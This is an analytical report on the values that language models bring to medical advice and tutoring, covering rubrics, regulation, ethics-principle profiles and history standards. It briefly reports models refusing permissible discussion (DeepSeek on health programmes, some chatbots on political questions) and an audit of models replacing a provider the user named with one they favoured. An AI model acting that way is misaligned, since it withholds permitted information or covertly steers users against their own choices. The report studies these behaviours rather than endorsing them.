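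The researchers gave GPT-4 the same facts about this case each time, but told it to answer as the boy's doctor, his insurance company or his parents. GPT-4 recommended the hormone when answering as the doctor, but offered a scientific rationale for refusing to pay for it when answering as the insurer, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

This 2024 demonstration covered one case and used a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen. There is nothing wrong with a model arguing an insurer's side when instructed to, but it becomes a problem when a parent reads the refusal without knowing about the instruction.

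Steering does not always work as intended. Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's authors, decided which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, then compared his choices with those of three models. When he supplied samples of his decisions as guidance, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away. Kohane was the only judge, so the test measured agreement with one doctor.

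### Newer tests of commercial and institutional steering

Commercial steering has become a more practical concern since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined sponsored recommendations in twelve models, running each experiment a hundred times per model, and found that users could counter them with a short prompt asking for a table. This helps people who already suspect that a recommendation is sponsored. The advertising that companies openly describe is more cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, it mostly consisted of clearly labelled units, and that no company had disclosed an auction for placing paid content inside the text of an answer.

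Wójcik and colleagues searched the literature in July 2026 and found only five sources with direct evidence about health chatbots' answers or how people use them. None established that a chatbot steers patients towards its owner's services, and one found the answers less commercially biased than an ordinary web search. Outside medicine, however, a large audit found models replacing the provider a user had named with one the models favoured. So companies are able to steer patients, but there is little sign so far that they do. Researchers who read only the text could also miss steering, because two chatbots may both tell a patient to see a doctor while only one offers a one-click booking with an affiliated clinic.

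### Scoring rubrics and HealthBench

Professional norms enter health models through rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The best-known set belongs to HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another language model checks which ones an answer meets. Some criteria work much like a decision threshold for when to send a person to the emergency department.

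*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 30% of those about whether the model should have asked for more information. Physicians had jointly validated the 34 criteria used in these cases, so people who accept the same standard still disagree about what meets it.

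Some of this disagreement comes from missing or ambiguous information rather than from differing values. Physicians split in 28% of cases when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but in only 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain, almost the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. Fuller case descriptions would therefore remove some of the disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the overall variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. A panel of three language models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural, but they agreed only moderately about which ones. Only two physicians voted in 94% of cases, so a split vote in those cases does not show which view most physicians hold.

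A rubric has more influence when developers train on it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the simplest, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. A rubric for a question about a severe headache might list "advises seeing a doctor today" as essential and "explains how to manage the pain at home" as optional. An answer that meets only the first would earn 1.0/1.3, or 77% of the possible reward, and one that meets only the second would earn 23%. A model trained on many such rubrics will learn to refer people early, and its users will never see the rubrics' weights.

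The researchers also compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. Models trained on them scored 34.8% and 35.9% on HealthBench, respectively. A developer could save physicians' time this way without lowering the score, but another model would then be choosing the criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) is more cautious and trains only on criteria about which physicians strongly agreed. This avoids favoring some physicians' views over others', but where they disagree, the model keeps whatever position it had from earlier training.

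OpenAI describes its rubrics as a way to measure progress. It reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses and help define what a good answer looks like. The views of a few hundred physicians now reach the more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers 525 cases from clinicians' own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on it, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Other physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The physicians who were tested surely left out some things that mattered, but they may also have disagreed with the criteria about what belongs in an answer, and the score does not distinguish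 between the two.

### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

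The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the model's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy in May. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It would apply to a federal veterans' hospital buying a clinical assistant, but not to a private hospital buying one or a school district buying an AI tutor.

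Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. The order's idea of neutrality is also a problem because, as Brookings points out, its examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Informed people disagree about how much these concepts explain, so a government that classifies them as ideology has taken a side. It would be hard for a health assistant to explain why the care-management algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were without mentioning these concepts.

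China regulates content more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power. Official positions can also appear in medical answers. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek called traditional Chinese medicine a "treasure of the Chinese nation" without mentioning its documented risks, and refused to discuss the drawbacks of government health programmes. This may be due to the rules or to training text in which such praise is common.

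### Whether a model can be neutral

In an account of its training methods that Finke and Casper quote, DeepSeek says that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people apply it. The arithmetic of the 60–40 split is a good reason to doubt this, since the model defaults to the majority's position before anyone applies it.

Brookings, drawing on work by Stanford researchers, gives further reasons why full neutrality is impossible. Training text leans one way or another, users bring their own politics, and a moderate position is still a position. On some questions, the middle position is also wrong or doesn't exist. A tutor that gave slavery and tariffs equal weight as causes of secession would mislead its pupils, and a doctor must either continue or withdraw life support for a premature baby.

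But some answers are more slanted than others. A legal assistant that sets out what both Posner and Shiffrin would say about breaking a contract leaves the client freer to decide than one that only recommends breach. The Stanford researchers therefore want developers to approximate neutrality by declining some questions, presenting all reasonable views or labelling slanted answers.

Declining to answer works well when nobody needs the answer. Most of the seven chatbots that Brookings tested with a political quiz picked an option after one or two reminders, although Gemini kept refusing and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Little is lost if a chatbot will not rate the two main American parties, but a doctor who has to decide about an involuntary hold tonight would lose more. Presenting all reasonable views is more helpful, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that judgment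 can itself be contested. Readers can at least examine it, because they can see which views were included.

Outsiders cannot yet measure well how closely a model matches the political stance its developer intended. Grok moved to the right on one political quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests of political bias, but Brookings found too little published detail to tell whether the two companies are measuring the same thing.

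## How medical models weigh autonomy, benefit, harm and fairness

Researchers who test the values of medical models usually start from four principles that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in the late 1970s. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* describes their framework as the dominant theory in modern medical ethics.

### Four principles without a ranking

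Respect for autonomy requires doctors to let patients who are able to make their own decisions about their care do so. According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, it also requires doctors to give patients information and make sure they understand it. Beneficence requires doctors to do the patient good, and nonmaleficence requires them not to cause harm. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits, risks and resources, so it also concerns people other than the patient. Beneficence can conflict with autonomy, as when a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life, and with justice, as when a drug uses up a large part of a hospital's budget.

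All four principles are prima facie obligations. As *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* explains, this means a doctor must fulfil each one unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The framework doesn't rank the obligations in advance, because which one is stronger depends on the case. A fixed ranking would be easier to apply but would sometimes give absurd answers. Surgeons could not operate if nonmaleficence always came first, since every incision does some harm, and doctors would have to prescribe whatever a patient demanded if autonomy always came first.

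The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert saw the lack of a ranking among the principles as a defect. In a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, they object that no moral theory ties the principles together, so the framework cannot generate clear rules for action. A doctor who has to choose between principles must then draw on values from outside the framework.

The Spanish bioethicist Diego Gracia ranks the principles, putting nonmaleficence and justice above autonomy and beneficence. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies this ranking to babies born at about 22 weeks and concludes that the duty not to cause useless pain outweighs a family's wish to do everything possible. American practice leans the other way. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write from the Mayo Clinic that autonomy often takes precedence when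 the principles conflict. Two doctors who accept all four principles can therefore treat the same patient differently because they rank the principles differently.

### How ValuePrism infers priorities from choices

Chandak and colleagues gave twelve models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas from ValuePrism, a forced-choice test. Each dilemma requires a choice between two defensible options, and researchers infer a model's priorities from many such choices. Asking a model which principle it values most would be simpler, but earlier studies found that models often act against the values they state, and physicians do too.

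Each option in a case has a tag for each of the four principles: +1 for promoting the principle, −1 for violating it and 0 for being neutral. The people and models taking the test never see the tags. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first option's gives four numbers, called the value-difference vector, which show what a decision-maker gains and gives up by choosing the first option. The researchers accepted only cases in which some of these numbers were positive and others negative, so that neither option was better on every principle.

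They then assume that a decision-maker attaches a weight, w, to each principle. If p is the probability of choosing the first option and Δ is the difference in tags, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when the two options are equally likely and positive when the first is more likely.

In the psychiatric emergency, for example, ValuePrism tags an involuntary hold as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice. The tags for discharge and all the weights in this table are invented.

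| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Discharge (invented) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Weight (invented) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference × weight | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The last row sums to −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of choosing the hold. If the weight on autonomy were only 0.1, the sum would be +0.5 and the chance would rise to 62%.

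In the study the calculation runs the other way. The researchers know the tags and the choices, and look for the four weights that best reproduce the choices across all 50 cases. They then convert the weights into a profile of four shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = e^(w/T) / (the sum of e^(w/T) over all four principles)

T controls how strongly the profile exaggerates differences between the weights. The researchers simulated 500 decision-makers with known priorities and chose 0.262, the T that best recovered those priorities. At this value, the invented weights give autonomy 45%, beneficence 31%, nonmaleficence 14% and justice 10%. At a T of 1, the same weights would give autonomy only 30%. The shares are therefore useful mainly for comparing decision-makers on the same scale, and a 45% share does not mean that the decision-maker favored autonomy in 45% of the cases.

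### Steady answers and different priorities

The researchers used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. It is 0 when all answers to a case are the same and 1 when they split evenly. Eleven of the twelve models never changed their answer in at least half of the cases, so each had a median entropy of 0. The physicians' median was 0.855, the entropy of an 18–7 split among 25 people.

The two entropy figures measure different things. Each model answered every case ten times, so the models' figure shows how much a model's own answers varied. Each physician answered once, so the physicians' figure shows disagreement between people. A single physician who answered ten times might be just as steady as a model. In a fairer comparison, between pairs, any two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of the cases, and any two physicians in 38% to 82%. The models agreed with one another more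 than the physicians did, but by much less than the entropy figures suggest.

The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. Rewording also made little difference. In a test of three models, the answer changed in fewer than 9% of trials after a paraphrase, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. When they reversed a morally important detail, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, the answer changed in 23% of trials. This suggests that the models were responding to the values in the case, although most of their answers stayed the same.

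The explanations for these steady answers mentioned, on average, 86% of the principles at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally. They tended to give more space to the principles that favoured the recommended option.

The models' profiles differed a good deal. The table shows the physicians' pooled votes and the profiles of seven of the twelve models, which the researchers tested in January 2026.

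| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
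| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

To decide whether a model was unusual, the researchers measured how far each physician's profile lay from the pooled profile of the others. Eight models fell within the range that covered 95% of these distances. The four outside it, at the bottom of the table, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight. All twelve models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians, whose shares ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%.

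### How far to trust the profiles

The profiles depend on tags that physicians do not agree on. A reader might question, for example, whether an involuntary hold violates justice. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on an average of only 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, and only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. All eight had helped to build or approve the test, so outsiders might have agreed even less.

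The researchers then recalculated the profiles, replacing an original tag only when a majority of the new ratings supported a different one. Only 38 of the 400 tags changed, but just six of the twelve models kept their top principle, and just two kept the order of all four. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less, with GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still the furthest away. We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5.2 decided differently from this group of physicians, but less confident that it did so because it puts beneficence first.

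The finding that most models fall within the physicians' range also depends on the statistical method. A different method gave eight of the twelve models, rather than four, at least an 88% chance of lying outside that range. This method probably made the physicians look more alike than they are, because it had only one answer per case from each physician and so pulled their profiles towards the group average.

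The study's reference panel, the 25 physicians whose answers it compares with a model's, was a convenience sample recruited mainly through academic medical centres. Each physician gave about an hour without pay. Doctors elsewhere may weigh autonomy differently. *Confronting Patients’ Refusal to Undergo Treatment* surveyed 393 physicians in Lithuanian public hospitals and found that 64.1% and 73.0% would treat a patient despite the patient's refusal in two urgent cases. A model that seems to give autonomy little weight compared with the American panel might seem ordinary compared with a Lithuanian one.

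A model's profile can also change between versions. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Autonomy's share roughly doubled, to 12.0%, while justice's fell from 14.2% to 5.9%, and the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. The new version was just inside the physicians' range. It was also more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 92% of cases, up from 80%.

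### Rare diseases and the preference for justice

ValuePrism's twelve profiles have no common favourite, but a second study, which shares several authors with the first, found one among the models it tested. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 208 short cases about rare diseases, where evidence is thin and a single dose of gene therapy can cost more than $2 million. In one case, a 35-year-old woman with a worsening inherited disease of the nervous system asks for an experimental gene therapy. A few patients have improved on it, and nearly as many have suffered serious, irreversible harm. She understands the risk, and her neurologist and the ethics committee must decide whether to go ahead.

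GPT-4.1 wrote the cases using real diseases and symptoms, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. In each case, two principles conflicted. The models answered with a single letter and no explanation. The researchers then calculated a win rate for each principle, which is how often a model chose the option favouring that principle in the cases that involved it.

Justice had the highest win rate in all eleven models, from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. But no case that set justice against nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm, passed the quality checks. The results therefore show that the models favor justice over autonomy and beneficence, but not how they would weigh it against nonmaleficence.

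The researchers also divided justice into four kinds: giving priority to the sickest, correcting for barriers to care, distributing resources equally and doing the most good overall. Equal distribution made up the largest part of the models' choices for justice, and the researchers conclude that the models give too little weight to how ill a patient is. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not vary the severity of a patient's illness while keeping the rest of the case fixed. They also defined equal distribution in terms of whether a costly therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Someone who refuses a $2 million treatment for that reason may be thinking of the sicker patients whom the money could help.

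The study's other main finding is that the models' priorities varied with who had to make the decision. They tended to favour justice when a committee had to decide, and moved towards autonomy and beneficence when a medical team or an individual did. For the three GPT models the researchers examined most closely, the odds of choosing autonomy were 3.72 times as high when a medical team decided as when a committee did, and 5.71 times as high when an individual decided. The researchers call this an authority bias and worry that it could reinforce inequalities of power.

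The cases do not allow such a clear reading, because the type of conflict varied with the decision-maker. Of the 357 answers in this analysis to cases involving justice, 324 concerned committees, 27 medical teams and six individuals. Autonomy therefore often competed with justice when a committee decided, and almost always with beneficence or nonmaleficence when an individual did. Suppose a model chooses autonomy 30% of the time against justice and 60% of the time against beneficence, whoever decides. If all the committee cases involve justice and all the individual cases involve beneficence, the odds of choosing autonomy will be (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5 times as high in the individual cases. This ratio is close to the one for medical teams, even though the decision-maker has no influence in this invented example. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give a model the same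 case twice and change only who decides.

If the shift is real, part of it may be appropriate. A patient deciding about her own treatment has no duty to balance the hospital's budget, but an allocation committee exists largely to protect patients who are not present. Zhao and colleagues did not test people on the cases, so nobody knows whether human committee members would have favoured justice more or less often than the models did.

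### Why one study finds uniformity and the other diversity

The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference. Committees had to decide 59.6% of the rare-disease cases in which the decision-maker was clear, and many of those were about who should get an expensive or scarce treatment. The most common conflict in ValuePrism is between autonomy and nonmaleficence, which appears in 28 of the 50 cases. The models in ValuePrism were also instructed to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and most people in that role would give less thought to the budget.

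The two studies also measure different things. A win rate shows which principle a model chooses most often, and several models can have the same top principle while differing on everything else. Zhao and colleagues found that the win rate for nonmaleficence ranged from 31% to 58%, and that models disagreed about whether to help a patient at the risk of harming her. A ValuePrism profile magnifies differences, so two models that agree on four cases out of five can still have quite different profiles if their disagreements all involve the same principle.

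The evidence suggests that models agree moderately often on the decisions themselves. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) put 60 yes-or-no dilemmas to five models. Any two models agreed 79% of the time on average, which is within the range that Chandak and colleagues found. All five agreed on 32 of the 59 dilemmas that every model answered. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024 that approved far fewer of the proposed actions than the others. Without it, the number of disputed cases falls from 27 to 14. The dilemmas were in English and had a median length of 18 words, so they left out most of what a doctor would want to know.

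Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the explanations in seven cases where all five models had said no, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two. This is a problem for any method that infers values from choices alone, including ValuePrism and the win rates.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides some independent evidence that models prefer equal treatment. It describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use that may have contributed to the illness. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the history, 3.2% gave it to the patient with the history, and the rest left it to chance. Most of the twelve models tested nearly always left it to chance. Models using extended reasoning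 gave the kidney to the patient without the history 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models answering without it.

The models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. But they rated an allocation based on that responsibility as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Where models showed their reasoning, it usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility first and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

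This result supports the rare-disease finding only in a general way, because giving two patients an equal chance differs from limiting what one patient may cost. The result may also depend on how alike the patients are. Hosseini and colleagues mention earlier work in a similar setting where models rarely chose to flip a coin. They attribute the difference to their own two patients being identical apart from the behaviour.

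Differing from the human majority does not make the models wrong. Ethicists disagree about whether patients should lose priority because of how they have lived, and the people surveyed were mostly Western and educated. But a hospital that used one of these models to advise on allocation would be adopting a position that most respondents rejected.

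## Which history and which idea of good teaching AI tutors convey

A school that adopts an AI tutor also adopts the tutor's default positions in the old disputes over what pupils should learn and how a teacher should help them learn it.

### Comparing chatbots with state standards

GPT-4's answer on secession, which matched Florida's standards better than New York's, comes from a wider study by Korver and colleagues. They compared the history standards of nine states with answers from chatbots in the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. Three of the states usually vote Democratic (California, Maryland and New York), three usually vote Republican (Alabama, Tennessee and Texas), and the researchers counted the other three as swing states (Florida, Georgia and Michigan).

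To find where the standards differ, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, summarise how each state treats a topic. A second program grouped similar summaries, and Llama then wrote a question with three possible answers to tell the groups apart. The researchers kept five topics on which the states varied enough: the secession crisis, westward expansion, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and the Vietnam War. A text on the Industrial Revolution, for instance, may stress progress, stress human suffering, or give background without a clear judgment. Llama sorted the standards and the chatbots' answers in this way.

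An answer scores 1 for a state if it falls in the same group as the state's standards, 0.5 if the two are one step apart, and 0 if they are at opposite ends. The scores on secession are as follows.

| What the state's standards stress | Answer that puts slavery first | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery as the central cause (Florida) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A mixed account (New York) | 0.5 | 1 |
| States' rights or other causes | 0 | 0.5 |

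A state's overall score is the average over the five topics. If a chatbot matched a state on four topics and was one step away on the fifth, the state would score (4 × 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. A mixed answer never scores 0, so if a chatbot gave mixed answers on all five topics, every state would score at least 0.5.

Without any steering, the models framed the topics in similar ways. On secession, they almost always put slavery first. Their answers came closest to Florida's standards and were further from those of Texas, New York and Georgia. A state's standards were a poor match for its politics, and the models' answers were no closer to the standards of Democratic states in general than to those of Republican states.

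### When a model guesses what a state teaches

The researchers then tried to steer the models towards each state in three ways. They mentioned the state in the pupil's question, gave the model a hidden instruction to follow the state's standards, or gave it that instruction together with extracts from the standards.

GPT-4's answers barely changed, except when the researchers steered it towards Alabama, Tennessee, Texas, Georgia and Florida. For these states, it became vaguer about the cause of secession and gave more space to political and economic factors. This brought its answers closer to the first four states' standards but further from Florida's, which Llama had classed as putting slavery first. Florida's score on this topic fell from 1 to 0.5. GPT-4's answer for Florida seems to reflect the state's conservative reputation rather than its standards.

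Grok-4 made a similar mistake in the other direction. By default, it described westward expansion mainly from the point of view of the settlers and the nation, and Llama classified California's standards as taking the same view. When told to follow those standards, Grok-4 moved away from them by adding that critics had seen the expansion as an excuse for greed and racism.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The hidden instruction told the models to follow each state's "curriculum standards and ideology", so it partly prompted the guessing that the researchers object to. A company building a tutor could leave out "and ideology". The Florida result also depends on one label. The excerpt from Florida's standards lists sectionalism, slavery, states' rights and the balance of power in the Senate as causes of the Civil War, then requires pupils to analyse the role of slavery.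 A history teacher might well call that mixed, and on that reading GPT-4's vaguer answer was closer to Florida's standards. The researchers reviewed the groups themselves but do not report how often teachers or historians would agree with Llama.

Giving a model a state's standards should remove the need to guess what they say, and sometimes it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved closer to the standards of Georgia, Michigan, Maryland and New York. Given Florida's standards, it called slavery "the central and most important cause" of secession. With only the instruction, it had listed Lincoln's election and states' rights ahead of slavery, though it said slavery was at the heart of the other disagreements. Llama labelled the instruction-only answer mixed. The two answers make nearly the same claim about causes, so the label seems to depend a good deal on the order in which the causes are listed.

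In other cases the extracts made things worse. Alabama's standards on the growth of cities mention public health, upward mobility and new movements in art. Grok-4 worked these into an account of progress. Given the same extract, Gemini described crowded, unsanitary tenements as well as new opportunities, and Llama classed Gemini's answer as stressing suffering. Standards like Alabama's mostly list topics and give little guidance on what to conclude, so models can cover every topic and still differ in emphasis.

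The researchers chose the study's five topics because the states disagree about them, so the study provides little evidence about the rest of the curriculum. The developers have also since replaced the models. Even so, a school should not assume that a tutor follows the state's standards just because it was instructed to.

Default positions can also change with the language of the question. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. In every language the models mostly agreed that Romania's wartime government was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. In Hungarian, however, they often departed from the majority answer on whether Transylvania had a mainly Romanian population in 1918. Census records can answer that question, so a tutor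 that answers it differently in two languages must be wrong in one of them. Another statement, that the treaty which gave Transylvania to Romania was an injustice to Hungarians, is closer to a contested norm. Some of the differences between languages are probably due to chance, because the models had to answer yes or no, and for about a fifth to a quarter of the questions their answers varied across four identical runs.

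### Who should decide what a tutor teaches

The case for following the official curriculum rests partly on the state's democratic authority and partly on practical grounds, since pupils sit exams on it and a tutor that contradicts their teacher will confuse them. But many standards contain too little to follow. Korver and colleagues chose their nine states from only fifteen whose history standards had earned at least a B from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. The weaker standards often set out broad goals, so a tutor following them would have to supply most of the history itself. Official curricula can also be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, many southern schools taught that slavery had little to do with the Civil War.

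Errors of that kind are the best argument for following historians instead, because historians test claims against documents and do not have to win elections. But they agree much more on what happened, and often on why, than on what lesson schools should draw from it. A historian can establish what factory workers earned in 1850 and how many of their children died, but has no special authority over whether a short lesson on the Industrial Revolution should leave pupils with an impression of progress or of hardship.

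A tutor could instead present a range of views. Pupils would practise weighing arguments, and families with different convictions could all accept the tool. The danger is false balance, where the tutor gives a weak view as much weight as a strong one. A ten-year-old who asked for one paragraph may also be unable to use a four-paragraph answer.

Some conservatives want parents to have more say. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an article in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative think tank the Claremont Institute, points out that a parent can inspect a textbook but cannot easily find out what a chatbot might tell a child. A developer can also change a model's behaviour quickly, and a government would find it easier to bring a few models into line than all the country's teachers. The article proposes putting a fixed set of questions to every widely used model each year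 and publishing the answers, letting families choose schools whose tools reflect their values, and letting parents see their children's chats.

The comparison with textbooks is a strong argument even if the article is wrong that most models lean left. A liberal parent in Texas has the same reason to want the answers published. The proposals about choice and access are harder to accept in full. A class cannot easily discuss the Vietnam War if each family has picked its own version, and children have an interest in meeting views that their parents reject. A teenager may also ask a chatbot something because he can't ask it at home.

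The most defensible arrangement is probably for a school's AI tutor to take its facts and well-supported causes from historians, let the state choose its topics, and present several views where people disagree about how to judge an event.

### What GPT-5.1 prefers in a teacher

The second dispute is about teaching method. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, first asked experts what a good AI tutor should do and then tested whether GPT-5.1 had the same preferences. Ten experts, from fields such as educational science, media teaching and inclusion research, drew up 48 principles at a workshop. A panel of 23 then rated each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted agreement on a principle when at least 70% of the panel gave it an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. The panel agreed on 29 principles, including all seven about how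 learning works, such as treating mistakes as a chance to learn. It agreed on none of the four about emotion and the senses.

For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that fitted it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it, making 144 scenarios in all. GPT-5.1 chose between the two scenarios in each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 choices.

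To turn the choices into a ranking, Autenrieth used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that the appeal of a scenario varies a little each time, following a bell curve with a mean μ, called its utility, and a spread σ. The probability of choosing scenario x over scenario y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that a tutor who gives hints has a utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and that a tutor who explains everything first has a utility of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the hints is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If the gap between the utilities were 2 instead of 0.6, it would be about 98%. As with ValuePrism's weights, Autenrieth worked backwards from the choices to the utilities and spreads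 that fit them best. Only the gaps between utilities matter, so a negative utility means that a scenario usually lost, and nothing more.

The fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.8% of the pairs. GPT-5.1 contradicted itself, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in only 22 of 10,000 random sets of three scenarios. Random choices would produce about 2,500 such contradictions. Autenrieth takes this as a sign of a coherent set of values. But about two thirds of the pairs compared different kinds of scenarios, such as one written to fit a principle and one written to contradict a principle, so a model could look quite consistent just by telling good examples from bad ones.

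GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another, but the experts were divided on emotional support. In a later round, 17 of them considered what an AI tutor should do for a pupil under stress. One wanted it to give emotional support directly, eight wanted it to notice the stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight supported both approaches, depending on the situation. Sceptics on the panel worried about manipulation and whether a machine's sympathy can be authentic. GPT-5.1, by contrast, consistently favoured emotionally responsive tutors, and scenarios about emotion won 60% of their comparisons, more than those in any other area.

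The preference is plausible, but the 60% is weak evidence for it because it averages over the good, neutral and bad scenarios in each area. The bad scenarios in other areas included a tutor that presents Western culture as superior and one that sorts pupils by cultural background. These lost nearly every comparison and pulled down their areas' averages. None of the five lowest-ranked scenarios came from the emotional area, so its high average may be partly due to milder bad examples. The experts and the model also answered different questions. A tutor that notices stress and sends the pupil to a teacher is emotionally responsive, and most of the panel would have approved of it.

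Autenrieth's second example of a divergence has a similar problem. GPT-5.1 strongly rejected false balance and preferred a tutor that separates facts from opinions. The experts considered whether an AI should actively teach values: five said it should, three wanted it to stay neutral, and nine saw a place for both. Someone who wants a tutor to be neutral about values can still object to false balance about facts.

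People outside the panel may dispute its view more than the panellists' agreement suggests. Panellists could nominate further experts. When they ranked four types of tutor, none put the one focused on achievement first, and 82% put it last. Many parents and education ministers would disagree. In one scenario, the tutor explains a rule fully before any practice, which Autenrieth contrasts with the recommended approach of letting pupils find the pattern themselves. Plenty of teachers defend explaining first, especially for beginners. GPT-5.1 matched the panel's position on this point, but the panel did not represent the dispute. Autenrieth tested only this model, and only in German.

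### Answers or hints

A tutor that asks pupils "What do you notice?" came fifth of the 144 scenarios in GPT-5.1's ranking. Ordinary ChatGPT often behaves differently. Its developers accept that students can use it as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). A model's forced choices about teaching may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when a pupil pastes in a homework question.

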